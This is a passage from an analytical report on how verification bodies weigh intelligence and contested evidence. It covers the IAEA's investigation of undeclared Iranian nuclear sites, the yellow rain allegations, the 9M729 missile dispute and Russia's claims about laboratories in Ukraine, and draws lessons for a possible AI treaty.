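Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had an explosives testing area with two bunkers, and a group of support buildings nearby. In July 2019 satellite images showed the support buildings being demolished, immediately after the Agency had told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad and about a month before it asked about Marivan. Iran may have guessed where the inspectors would want to go next. Iran said that a ministry had sold the area to a private buyer, who knocked the buildings down for scrap metal.

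Iran refused access in January 2020 and allowed it later that year. Inspectors again found processed uranium. After their visit the bunkers disappeared as well, and Iran said looters had stripped them before the authorities demolished what was left.

Iran said that an organisation from another country had supported a mine there until 1994 and that nobody used the area afterwards. Satellite images showed activity there after 1994. The other country told the Agency that Iran's information did not link the organisation's work to the uranium particles. Iran also called the Agency's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although they matched both the satellite images and what the inspectors had seen. The match was good evidence that the photographs showed the real site, but it did not establish what Iran had been testing there.

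In 2023 Iran gave more information about a laboratory at the mine. The Agency accepted this as a possible explanation for the depleted uranium and stopped pursuing the matter. It still assesses that Iran tested explosives and shielding at Marivan in preparation for using neutron detectors. Such detectors could show whether a neutron initiator, the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction, had worked. But the uranium particles now add little support to this assessment, because they may have come from the mine's laboratory.

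### Which conclusions still depended on documents

The Agency's conclusions about Turquzabad and Varamin had the strongest physical evidence, but the samples did not prove everything it said about either site. There were no useful samples from a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran.

| Conclusion | What the Agency obtained for itself | What still relied largely on other information |
|---|---|---|
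| Turquzabad stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment. | Several types of uranium particle, and commercial images of containers leaving | The origin of some of the contents |
| Varamin was a uranium conversion plant. | Processed uranium, and commercial images that contradicted Iran's account | Details of the equipment and how Iran packed it |
| Iran tested explosives at Marivan for nuclear purposes. | Images and observations of the bunkers | The purpose of the tests |
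| Iran processed uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian. | Accounts showing that uranium was missing from a declared laboratory | The drilling and later use of the metal |

Iran had levelled Lavisan-Shian in 2003 and 2004, so the Agency saw no point in sampling it. Based on photographs and other information about a disc of natural uranium metal, the Agency concluded that Iran had drilled at least one disc into flakes there in 2003 and chemically processed the flakes at least twice. Inspectors searched for the disc at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had made similar ones. They could not identify it or rule out that someone had melted and recast it. In January 2022 the Agency told Iran that the matter was "no longer outstanding". It later explained that further work was unlikely to be fruitful, which did not mean that it accepted Iran's account.

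The laboratory's uranium accounts later provided evidence that did not come from Israel. In 2022, the Agency measured uranium from the laboratory as Iran was dissolving it, and found a discrepancy with Iran's declaration. Two years later, it told Iran that uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was missing and that measurement error could not explain the loss. Iran rejected the calculation. Even if the Agency was right, the missing uranium shows only that some of the metal could have gone elsewhere, not that anyone drilled a disc at Lavisan-Shian.

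Uranium dust was still present at Varamin 16 years after the demolition. If State B moved the chips out of the smelter, they might leave no comparable trace, so the verification body would depend more on inventories, such as a record of chips State B had bought and could not account for.

### How far the archive confirms the older documents

The archive describes the same weapons programme as the alleged studies and reportedly reached the Agency by a different route. The intelligence Israel supplied also helped lead inspectors to undeclared uranium, which the alleged studies had not clearly done. Uranium in the soil at Varamin is harder to fake than a drawing of a missile warhead, because a forger would have to go to the site to put it there. This evidence makes it more likely that the older documents were broadly genuine.

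The archive also suggests that the Agency's 2015 assessment was too mild. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, whom FDD quotes, concluded that the assessment "was not correct" and that Iran's programme had been more advanced than the Agency had judged. For example, the Agency had found Iran's activities at the Gchine uranium mine consistent with Iran's explanations. But the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group highly critical of Iran's nuclear programme, says papers in the archive show that Iran's leaders decided in 2003 to invent a civilian history for the mine.

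In 2015 the Agency played down one indication that Iran had worked on neutron initiators, but in May 2025 it assessed that Iran had made and tested them in 2003. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) quotes the Agency as saying that Iran had "integrated" the initiators into scaled-down implosion systems. Evidence of work in 2003 does not show that the undated paper Kelley criticised is authentic.

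The archive confirms the older documents only partly, because Israel wanted Iran to be found guilty and had sole possession of the papers before it shared them. If Israel had helped to forge any of the earlier documents, it could have added matching forgeries to the archive. Even if the whole archive were genuine, that would not prove that every page received in 2005 was genuine too.

A better test would compare the archive with records Israel was unlikely to have seen. The archive reportedly contains "deception folders", in which Iranian officials recorded the false information they had given inspectors so that they could repeat it consistently. The Agency could compare those folders with its own confidential notes of the same meetings, but it has not said publicly whether it has done so.

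### Iran's case against the evidence

Iran objected to the Agency's May 2025 assessment in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It said the main conclusions came entirely from Israel, an enemy that had killed Iranian scientists and attacked Iranian sites. It also objected that Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel could therefore help start an investigation of Iran while its own weapons programme was not subject to Agency inspection.

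Israel belongs to the IAEA, so it could share information like any other member. Its hostility to Iran was a reason to test its information carefully, and the Agency tested it with samples from Turquzabad and Varamin. Iran's objection is much stronger where the Agency had no such samples, as at Lavisan-Shian. The complaint about unequal treatment is also fair, but it has no bearing on whether there was uranium at Varamin.

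If Israel had planted the uranium as sabotage, the samples would not be evidence against Iran. This is conceivable, since Israeli agents had just spent hours inside a Tehran warehouse. But the *Explanatory Note* from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA argued largely by elimination that outsiders had probably put the particles there, because Iran had found no technical reason for them. In 2025 Iran said its security services had found further clues and that it could provide more information.

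A saboteur would have needed several kinds of uranium, including particles like those from Iran's imported centrifuge parts, and would have had to reach more than one site unnoticed. The Agency also said that particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, although Iran complained that it had never received this information. Sabotage would not explain the uranium missing from the laboratory's accounts or the activity in the satellite images. Inspectors might still find it hard to exclude sabotage if they found only one type of particle at a single site.

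Iran's better complaint was about procedure. It said the Agency had never asked it about the neutron initiators, or the uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin, before putting them in the report. Iran had spent years refusing to answer simpler questions, so asking earlier might not have helped. But the Agency would have had a stronger position if it had put each allegation to Iran before reporting it to the Board.

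### The finding of June 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a comprehensive account of Iran's undeclared nuclear material. The report was completed on 31 May 2025. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes its central conclusion that the sites had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and that some of the work had used undeclared material. Iran's reply quotes another passage, in which the Agency said it had no credible indications of such a programme at present. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also distinguished clear past violations from a current secret programme.

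On 12 June the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. France, Germany, Britain and the United States had introduced the resolution. Its text, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), does not mention the archive or Israel.

The Board based its finding of noncompliance on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities, a narrower basis than the report's account of the past. It found separately that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The resolution's preamble repeats the conclusion that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, but does not include Marivan among these sites.

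For the Iran finding, the governors had a record of unanswered letters, refused visits and explanations that did not fit the samples. They did not have to decide what a building that no longer existed had been for, as they had in the Syrian case. A governor could doubt the account of neutron initiators and still vote for the finding, because Iran had to explain the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin regardless of who had told the inspectors where to look.

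The Board put off deciding when to report the finding to the Security Council. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, diplomats said reporting it would need a second resolution, as it had when the Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 and referred it in February 2006. The June resolution also supported a diplomatic solution, including the US-Iran talks then under way.

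### The war and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran the next day, 13 June, saying it was acting to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. American aircraft joined in on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. An operation of this size must have been planned long before the vote. The resolution did not authorise force. The Agency had just reported that it had no credible indications of a current secret weapons programme, so Israel's claim of an urgent threat needed other evidence.

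The timing still damaged the Agency. A government in Iran's position could reasonably fear that answering inspectors' questions would help an enemy choose targets, and that a finding against it would make an attack easier to justify.

Before the war, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By February 2026, Iran was still refusing to say what had happened to it or to let inspectors into its enrichment sites, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. A new wave of American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February, according to a UN Human Rights Council paper.

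On 4 June 2026 the IAEA issued another report. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, said that inspectors still could not verify the enriched uranium, which would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Agency called this lack of access a matter of compliance with the safeguards agreement. Murphy, reporting on the Syrian investigation after the August inspections there, wrote that the Agency had made no progress in Iran.

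The inspectors had confirmed Israel's tips by going to the sites and taking samples. Without access, they can study satellite images and read what governments send them, but they have far fewer ways to check whether a new tip is true.

### Leaks from the Agency

Iran had also obtained some of the inspectors' secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that the stolen archive contained confidential IAEA records with notes in Persian. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, says Iranian officials appear to have used the records to prepare misleading answers. According to OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes*, the records circulated among Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006, but this claim came from unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence officials.

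If the report is right, confidential Agency papers were reaching Tehran at about the time the Agency received the alleged studies, and the American refusal to let Iran have copies looks more reasonable. Iran could have learned what the inspectors knew and perhaps who had told them.

The Agency could also check the archive by comparing these records with its own files to establish whether the records were genuine. The Persian notes would be harder to authenticate, because an intelligence service could have obtained the records on its own and added the notes.

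In its May 2025 report, the Agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired highly confidential Agency documents. Albright and colleagues say the documents included questions that inspectors were planning to ask. They note that the Agency did not explain in the report how Iran got the documents. Iran called the accusation slander and said the Agency had offered no proof.

A week later, Iranian state television said that the country's intelligence services had obtained thousands of documents about Israel's nuclear plans, but did not say how, according to AFP's *Iran obtained 'sensitive' Israeli intelligence* (2025). The intelligence ministry said it would publish some of the documents and might exchange others with allies, according to the state news agency IRNA (2025). It also claimed that international bodies had repeated false reports sent by Israel "almost verbatim", in the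 words of the state broadcaster Press TV (2025).

Iran then published documents that it said proved collusion between the Agency's leadership and Israel. *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an online encyclopaedia article that largely follows the Iranian account, repeats the charge. The documents need the same tests as the archive, since a government with a stake in the matter said it had taken them from an enemy and chose which ones to release. If they are genuine Agency records that Iran took from Israel, confidential material had reached Israel. If Iran took them from the Agency, their publication supports the accusation that Iran had called slander.

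Similar wording in Israeli and Agency documents would not prove collusion, because the Agency had to describe the Israeli information to ask Iran about it. It would be a serious problem if the Agency had adopted Israeli conclusions without checking them, or had given Israel inspection results that it withheld from other members, but similar wording alone cannot show either. The evidence of uranium came from samples, not from an Israeli report.

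### Whether stolen papers should count

In 2020 Iran argued that the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to give reasons for requesting access, and that papers from a "so-called secret operation" were not a valid reason. It said that accepting them would set a bad precedent. States may steal more if a verification body will use what they steal. The test-ban treaty's rule on lawful collection would probably exclude papers stolen from a warehouse in another country's capital, but the IAEA's statute has no such restriction.

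The Agency probably could not have prevented the theft by refusing the archive, because Israel had its own reasons to want the papers. Netanyahu also went on television and to the UN to announce what Israel had, so the Agency could not have avoided knowing about it. If it had ignored the tip about Turquzabad, inspectors would probably never have found the uranium there.

Stealing documents can also prompt the target to destroy other evidence. Netanyahu himself said that the raid had led Iran to start clearing Turquzabad. FDD criticised the Agency in 2019 for not promptly inspecting every site named in the archive, and the demolition at Marivan that July supports the criticism. But the Agency needed time to check whether the papers were real. A sensible compromise is to require less confidence for an inspection than for a finding, since a wasted inspection does much less harm than a false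 accusation.

Stolen papers could then justify questions and a visit, provided the accused state got copies. A finding about what that state had done would need evidence from another source. The Agency's conclusions about Turquzabad and Varamin meet this standard reasonably well, but its detailed account of Lavisan-Shian probably does not.

The Board avoided much of this problem by basing its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate, but that approach is also open to abuse. A rival could send a verification body a series of forged allegations, and the accused state would have to answer them all or risk a finding for refusing. In Iran's case, the Agency had found uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin before the Board made its finding, so Iran had to explain physical evidence as well as documents supplied by another state.

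## Accusations between great powers: yellow rain, the 9M729 missile and laboratories in Ukraine

North Korea, Syria, Iraq and Iran were all much weaker than the United States, and none could veto a Security Council resolution. Inspectors also had a legal right to enter each of them. Under an AI agreement, the most serious accusations would probably be between great powers. Washington and Moscow have often accused each other of breaking arms control treaties, and three of those disputes are especially relevant to how outsiders can judge intelligence. In 1981 the United States said Soviet-supplied toxins were killing people in Southeast Asia. In 2014 it said Russia had tested a prohibited missile, and in 2022 Russia said the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. An accusation can fail because the evidence is bad or because nobody has the authority to examine it,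 and the importance of each problem varied across the three disputes.

### The yellow rain samples

On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, said that Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia were using poisons made by moulds. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans toxins as well as germs. Most of the reports from Laos came from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists before 1975. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, after which people vomited, bled and sometimes died. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives the American count of 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos by the end of 1981.

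The United States made a similar charge about Afghanistan on less evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), a senior official said in March 1982 that Soviet chemical weapons had killed more than 3,000 Afghans, but a State Department spokesman acknowledged that there was no physical evidence, such as a chemical projectile.

Haig was referring to trichothecenes, poisons that molds produce naturally on damp grain. An army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, had suggested them as the cause in July 1981 because the refugees' symptoms resembled trichothecene poisoning. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then found three of them on plant fragments reportedly collected from a Cambodian battlefield.

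No Western observer had seen an attack, so the samples came from people who said they had. Refugees scraped yellow spots off leaves and rooftops, carried them to Thailand and gave them to relief workers or officials. One sample passed from Hmong fighters to an American at a refugee camp, then to a visiting ABC News crew, then to a chemist in New Jersey. The samples had no proper chain of custody (a record of who held each one and how they kept it), so nobody could rule out that a sample had been contaminated or had come from somewhere else.

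Other laboratories then failed to find the toxins. Meselson and Perry Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, collected the results:

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine, and some environmental samples | Trichothecenes in nearly 40 per cent of the blood and urine samples, and in some environmental ones |
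| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental | None found |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 of blood, urine or tissue | None found |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None found |
| French defence research centre | Number not given | None found |

The Minnesota laboratory had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled them in much larger amounts than the traces it was now looking for. Meselson and Perry Robinson think some of that material may have contaminated the samples. The laboratory's highest reading was 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2. The American and British defence laboratories tested portions of the same sample and could not confirm the result, although they should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

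Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down in storage. Tucker notes that a US Navy researcher had found trichothecenes can disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But such rapid breakdown also makes the positive results harder to explain, since Minnesota received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. Blood tests have the same problem. In experiments on monkeys, a breakdown product of T-2 was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, while most refugees gave blood weeks after they said they had been exposed.

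Researchers still disagree about whether any of the control samples, which came from people who had not reported an attack, tested positive. Meselson and Perry Robinson cite an internal American report from 1987 that listed 24 of 146 controls as positive. Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents for *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* and say that every control was negative and 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive. The repeated figure of 146 may be a coincidence, or somebody may have mislabelled one group as the other. The samples no longer exist, so nobody can retest them.

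### The witnesses

The early interviews about yellow rain were poor evidence. In 1979 a US Army team questioned only refugees whom its Hmong interpreters had selected as witnesses to chemical attacks, which excluded anyone who might have contradicted those witnesses. Its questionnaire assumed that an incident had occurred, because it began by asking about the person's health beforehand and where they were when it happened. Refugees also had a reason to please American officials, who might help them emigrate.

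From November 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments re-interviewed some of the same people and questioned their neighbours. One man had said he witnessed attacks on a village. When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in a distant part of the jungle, he said others had told him about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia mountain, where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, said he had never experienced one. Three families from neighbouring houses could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

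The team also investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical confirmation of any. In late 1985 it reported that the information from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The US government did not publish this. Meselson and Perry Robinson learned of it from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

Other evidence that should have existed was also missing. More than half of the interviews summarised in Haig's 1982 report mentioned rockets, but nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition. A retired CIA officer wrote that his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, including some who had fought where the attacks supposedly happened, and that none knew anything about such weapons.

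### What the UN experts could examine

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to have the allegations investigated. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed the resolution but had no veto in the Assembly. An Egyptian general, Ezmat Ezz, led the group of experts. Laos and Vietnam refused to admit the experts, so they interviewed refugees and doctors in Thailand and Pakistan and accepted whatever samples people gave them.

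The U.S. State Department telegram *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) reproduces the conclusions of the expert group's final report, which was about to be released. The experts could not collect samples or look for munitions at any alleged attack site in Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan. Most of the samples they analysed contained no detectable chemical warfare agent. Two Hmong refugees said yellow powder had fallen on them two weeks earlier, but their skin condition turned out to be a fungal infection at least three months old.

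The group considered some allegations stronger than others, including that irritants had been used in underground water channels in Afghanistan and some toxic material in the Hmong areas of Laos. It concluded that the allegations were not proven, but that it could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. This conclusion was reasonable given that the group had not been allowed to visit the sites, and each side could cite the part that supported its position.

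The experts also relied on governments for much of the science. They accepted that the methods described to them for detecting trichothecenes were adequate, and said that positive blood tests could mean either an attack or natural exposure. They did not mention in their conclusions that the yellow samples were mostly pollen, which a scientist at Porton Down had discovered eleven months earlier, in January 1982. The telegram does not show whether anyone had told them.

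UN experts got a firmer result soon afterwards in the Iran-Iraq War, where they established that chemical weapons had been used, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Iran was the victim and controlled the places where the weapons had landed, so it could invite the experts in and show them patients and an unexploded bomb. In Laos and Cambodia, the accused side controlled most of the territory. With a hidden data centre, State B would likewise control both the smelter and the road to it.

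### Bees

Scientists in several countries examined at least 100 samples of the yellow material under microscopes, and all were mainly pollen. In November 1982 American officials said the Soviet Union had deliberately added the pollen to make what Watson called a "very clever mixture", in which particles of the right size would carry the toxin into people's lungs.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and had other specialists examine the samples. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found pollen from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, which would be very odd for a weapon made in a factory. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Thomas Seeley, who had studied honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and said they were bee faeces.

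Nobody in the group knew whether wild Asian honeybees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like rain. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai colleague saw it happen near Chiang Mai. Within minutes, bees flying too high to see easily dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. When the American field team went to check, a similar shower fell on its doctor and interpreter. Refugees who were shown bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison. Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976, when scientists from Nanjing traced a frightening "yellow rain" to bees.

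Critics of the bee explanation asked why people reported these showers only where communist forces were fighting rebels, since bees live elsewhere too. The Chinese case partly answers this, because people in Jiangsu reported showers when there was no war there. Another part of the answer is that American officials collected reports in refugee camps near the fighting and did not look for them elsewhere.

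The critics argued more convincingly that bees could not explain all the evidence. Katz and Singer point out that 43 per cent of the reports involving gas or powder mentioned colours other than yellow, that 69 alleged attacks were in Afghanistan, where such bee flights are unknown, and that bees do not account for the deaths. They also say that some environmental samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. Meselson and Perry Robinson reply that disease, explosives, smoke and tear gas could account for the illnesses and deaths. That is plausible, but neither they nor those who allege poisoning can prove their explanation in each case.

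Katz and Singer divided the evidence on yellow rain into 12 types, such as medical records and intercepted communications. They scored ten of these types for reliability and for how strongly they supported each explanation. On average, deliberate attacks scored 7.6 out of 10, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They concluded that chemical or toxin weapons had probably been used, but that the evidence was not enough to identify the agent or who was ultimately responsible.

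Setting out every score makes the method easy to criticise, as intended. Its main weakness is that several types of evidence overlap: the interviews, the list of attacks and part of the medical evidence all came from the same refugees, so the method partly counts one source several times. The paper also reports that refugee accounts from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 per cent of the time. But in an area under frequent air attack, an account with a vague date would often match some military flight by chance.

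The bee explanation accounts for the yellow samples very well, and little evidence remains for Haig's specific claim about trichothecenes. It does not rule out that someone used a chemical weapon in Laos.

### Governments that took a side

Britain, Canada and France publicly supported the American charge, while Australia was openly sceptical. Other governments investigated but kept quiet, some because they did not want to damage arms control talks. Britain endorsed the charge in December 1982, long after scientists at Porton Down had found pollen. An ally's public support may therefore be weak evidence of what its own experts have found.

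Scientists outside government were harder to convince. The Pugwash Newsletter (1982) reports that most participants at a 1982 meeting of Pugwash, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, thought the published evidence was far too little to support the allegations. The Soviet Union denied the charge and called it an excuse for American chemical rearmament. It then weakened its position with a far-fetched theory that American defoliation in Vietnam had helped a tall grass to grow, and that the moulds grew on this grass.

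As the scientific case weakened, American officials increasingly said that secret intelligence proved them right. SIPRI answered in its 1986 yearbook, which Tucker quotes, that "matters of international law must be judged on the basis of evidence presented". Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that waiting for conclusive proof would have endangered thousands of people. That is a good argument for raising the alarm and demanding access, but a much weaker one for naming the poison after a few laboratory results that nobody else had confirmed.

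Robert Gates told the Senate in 1991 that the CIA's allegation about Afghanistan had been false. The United States had still not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia by 2008, when Meselson and Perry Robinson were writing. Better rules for handling samples and interviews would have exposed most of the weaknesses in that charge within months, even without access to Laos.

### The 9M729: an accusation without published evidence

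The American accusation about the 9M729 missile was probably correct, but for years outsiders had almost no means of checking it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. After its on-site inspections ended in 2001, each side relied on its own intelligence and could raise complaints in the Special Verification Commission, where the parties met to discuss compliance. The commission had no inspectors and could not make a finding against a party.

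The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a prohibited cruise missile. It did not name the missile or say when and where the tests took place. American officials said more detail would endanger sources and methods. Independent analysts had to guess which of several Russian missiles the United States meant, and Russia said the charge was unsupported.

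The United States gave Russia more detail than it gave the public. According to the State Department's 2017 compliance report, the information American diplomats had given their counterparts included the coordinates of tests, the names of companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launch vehicle. The governments and experts who might have judged the dispute did not receive these details. In the dispute over the alleged studies, by contrast, the inspectors had held more of the evidence than Iran did.

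In November 2017 a White House official, Christopher Ford, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. American officials say that Russian negotiators had until then claimed not to know which missile the United States meant. After Ford named it, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its range was within the limit.

Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, gave the fullest public account a year later. The treaty allowed a party to test a sea-launched missile from the ground to more than 500 km if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. Coats said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that it knew could fly further than the treaty allowed.

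The explanation makes sense technically, but it depends on both kinds of test having used the same missile. Radar and satellites can measure how far a missile flies more easily than they can show that two missiles are identical. Coats did not say how American agencies knew this, and he published no flight data. An outside expert could confirm that the alleged scheme would work, but not that Russia had carried it out.

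In January 2019 Russia displayed the launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. A Russian general said that the 9M729 had a range of 480 km, slightly less than an older missile, because it carried a heavier warhead. The United States and several of its allies stayed away and said that a static display could not establish range. They were right, since range depends on fuel, engine and weight, and visitors could not measure these through a closed canister. Inspectors allowed to open the missile, weigh it and examine its fuel tank could have learned much more, but the two sides had not agreed on such a procedure.

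### Why NATO allies endorsed the charge

American officials gave NATO governments classified briefings, and the alliance's public position hardened. In December 2017 the allies said that a Russian missile system raised serious concerns. In July 2018 they said that the "most plausible assessment" was that Russia was in violation. On 4 December 2018 their foreign ministers stated their own conclusion that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

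This endorsement is better evidence than Britain's support over yellow rain, though it is still limited. Many European governments wanted to keep the treaty, and agreeing that Russia had broken it would make an American withdrawal easier to justify. The failure of the American claims about Iraq in 2003 also gave them a strong reason to question American intelligence. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that it could confirm the violation from its own intelligence. If Dutch agencies had collected that intelligence themselves, it was independent corroboration, but the public could not check this either.

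By December, however, the allies were under political pressure to support the US accusation. President Trump had announced in October 2018, six weeks before the foreign ministers' statement, that he intended to leave the treaty. An ally that still expressed doubts in December would have opened a public split in NATO and helped Russia. The July statement is therefore more informative than the December one, because the allies made it before they faced that pressure.

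States outside NATO had no briefings and did not unite behind either side. On 21 December 2018 the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution supporting the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. The vote was not on whether the missile broke the rules, so it does not show how governments judged the evidence. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Later that month the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, and Russia cited the test as proof that Washington had wanted to leave all along. The United States may well have wanted such missiles, particularly for Asia, but that would not make its accusation false.

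Stronger public evidence appeared six years later. In October 2025, Reuters reported Ukrainian officials as saying that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Pieces of wreckage photographed in a village in western Ukraine carried the missile's designation. The village is more than 600 km from Russia, so a missile launched from Russian soil must have exceeded the treaty's limit even if the Ukrainian figure is wrong. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in making this claim, and Russia could have modified the missile since 2018. Still, the wreckage gives outsiders evidence for the American charge that they can examine themselves, which nothing released before the treaty collapsed had done.

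If that reading is right, the United States had good intelligence but no impartial body to show it to. A small technical panel with security clearances from both sides might have compared the flight data with the missile itself. Russia would have had to let the panel examine the missile, and the United States would have had to reveal some of what it could detect.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

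In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found evidence of biological weapons work in laboratories supported by the United States. Since 2005 the Pentagon had helped Ukraine to secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks, as part of a wider effort first set up to deal with weapons left by the Soviet Union. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. Russia argued that this public health work concealed a military programme.

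The documents Russia supplied included agreements between the two governments, lists of pathogens, research plans and orders to destroy samples. Russia also submitted an American patent for a drone that would release mosquitoes carrying a toxic agent, and a letter in which a Ukrainian company asked a Turkish manufacturer about fitting a sprayer to a drone.

Much of this material could be authentic without supporting the charge, because the main dispute, as with Iraq's aluminium tubes, was about purpose. Laboratories that diagnose anthrax or cholera have to keep samples of them. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens so that fighting would not release them, which explains the destruction orders at least as well as a cover-up does. The United States replied that granting an inventor a patent does not mean that the government has built the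 device. The letter about the sprayer, if genuine, shows only that a company made an enquiry. Evidence of large-scale production, or of work on turning pathogens into an aerosol, would have been much more damaging, but Russia produced none that persuaded governments beyond its usual supporters.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories. Article V requires parties to consult one another to solve problems, and Russia invoked it to request a formal meeting in Geneva. The parties had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. That meeting ended without a definitive conclusion.

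The parties met in late August and September 2022. Russia presented its documents and questions, and American and Ukrainian officials responded with their own presentations and papers. The delegates could read what each side gave them and ask for explanations, but they could not send anyone to Ukraine, question laboratory staff under agreed rules or collect samples. They also worked by consensus, so both the accuser and the accused had to accept any conclusion, and the final report recorded that they had not reached one. Russia said its questions remained unanswered, while the United States said it had answered them and that the accusations were baseless.

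The 1982 UN report on yellow rain was also inconclusive, but independent experts had weighed the evidence and stated what they could not establish. In Geneva no group of experts had the job of weighing Russia's evidence, so the lack of agreement is almost no guide to the quality of its case.

### The vote on an investigation

Russia then turned to Article VI, which allows a party to complain to the Security Council and supply its evidence. It circulated 310 pages and proposed an investigative commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia, the United States, Britain and France. The commission would have reported by the end of November, about four weeks later. Diplomats would have been poorly placed to investigate laboratories in a country at war, though they might have negotiated over the wording of a report.

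On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto. The abstaining members included close American partners, such as Norway and Albania, and countries that had avoided taking sides on much of the war, such as India and Brazil. An abstention could mean that a government found the evidence weak, disliked the proposed commission or did not want to offend either side. There is little sign that Russia's documents changed the minds of states outside the dispute.

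The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told the Council in March that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. She later explained that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate the Russian claims, so her statement was not a finding that the laboratories were not developing weapons. The Secretary-General can send experts when a state alleges that someone has used biological weapons, but that procedure does not cover allegations of secret development.

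The published evidence gave governments little reason to believe Russia. But even if Russia had brought genuine production records or a credible defector, the meeting of the convention's members would still have been inconclusive, and the United States could have vetoed an investigation that won nine votes in the Security Council. Draft AI agreements that include vetoes face the same obstacle. Ukraine could have answered some of the questions by inviting independent experts to visit laboratories away from the fighting, though finding no violation at one laboratory would not have cleared the other 45 sites.

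## How courts and sanctions bodies handle secret evidence

The states that met in Geneva over the Ukrainian laboratories had no procedure for weighing intelligence. Criminal courts and sanctions bodies have developed several, because governments often want someone convicted or blacklisted without revealing how they know what he did. Most of the accused in these cases were individuals, who had much less power than a state to obstruct an investigation. But governments are just as afraid of exposing their sources, and judges have had to decide what to do when a government won't show its material to the accused, or even to the court.

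### Confidential leads at the Yugoslavia tribunal

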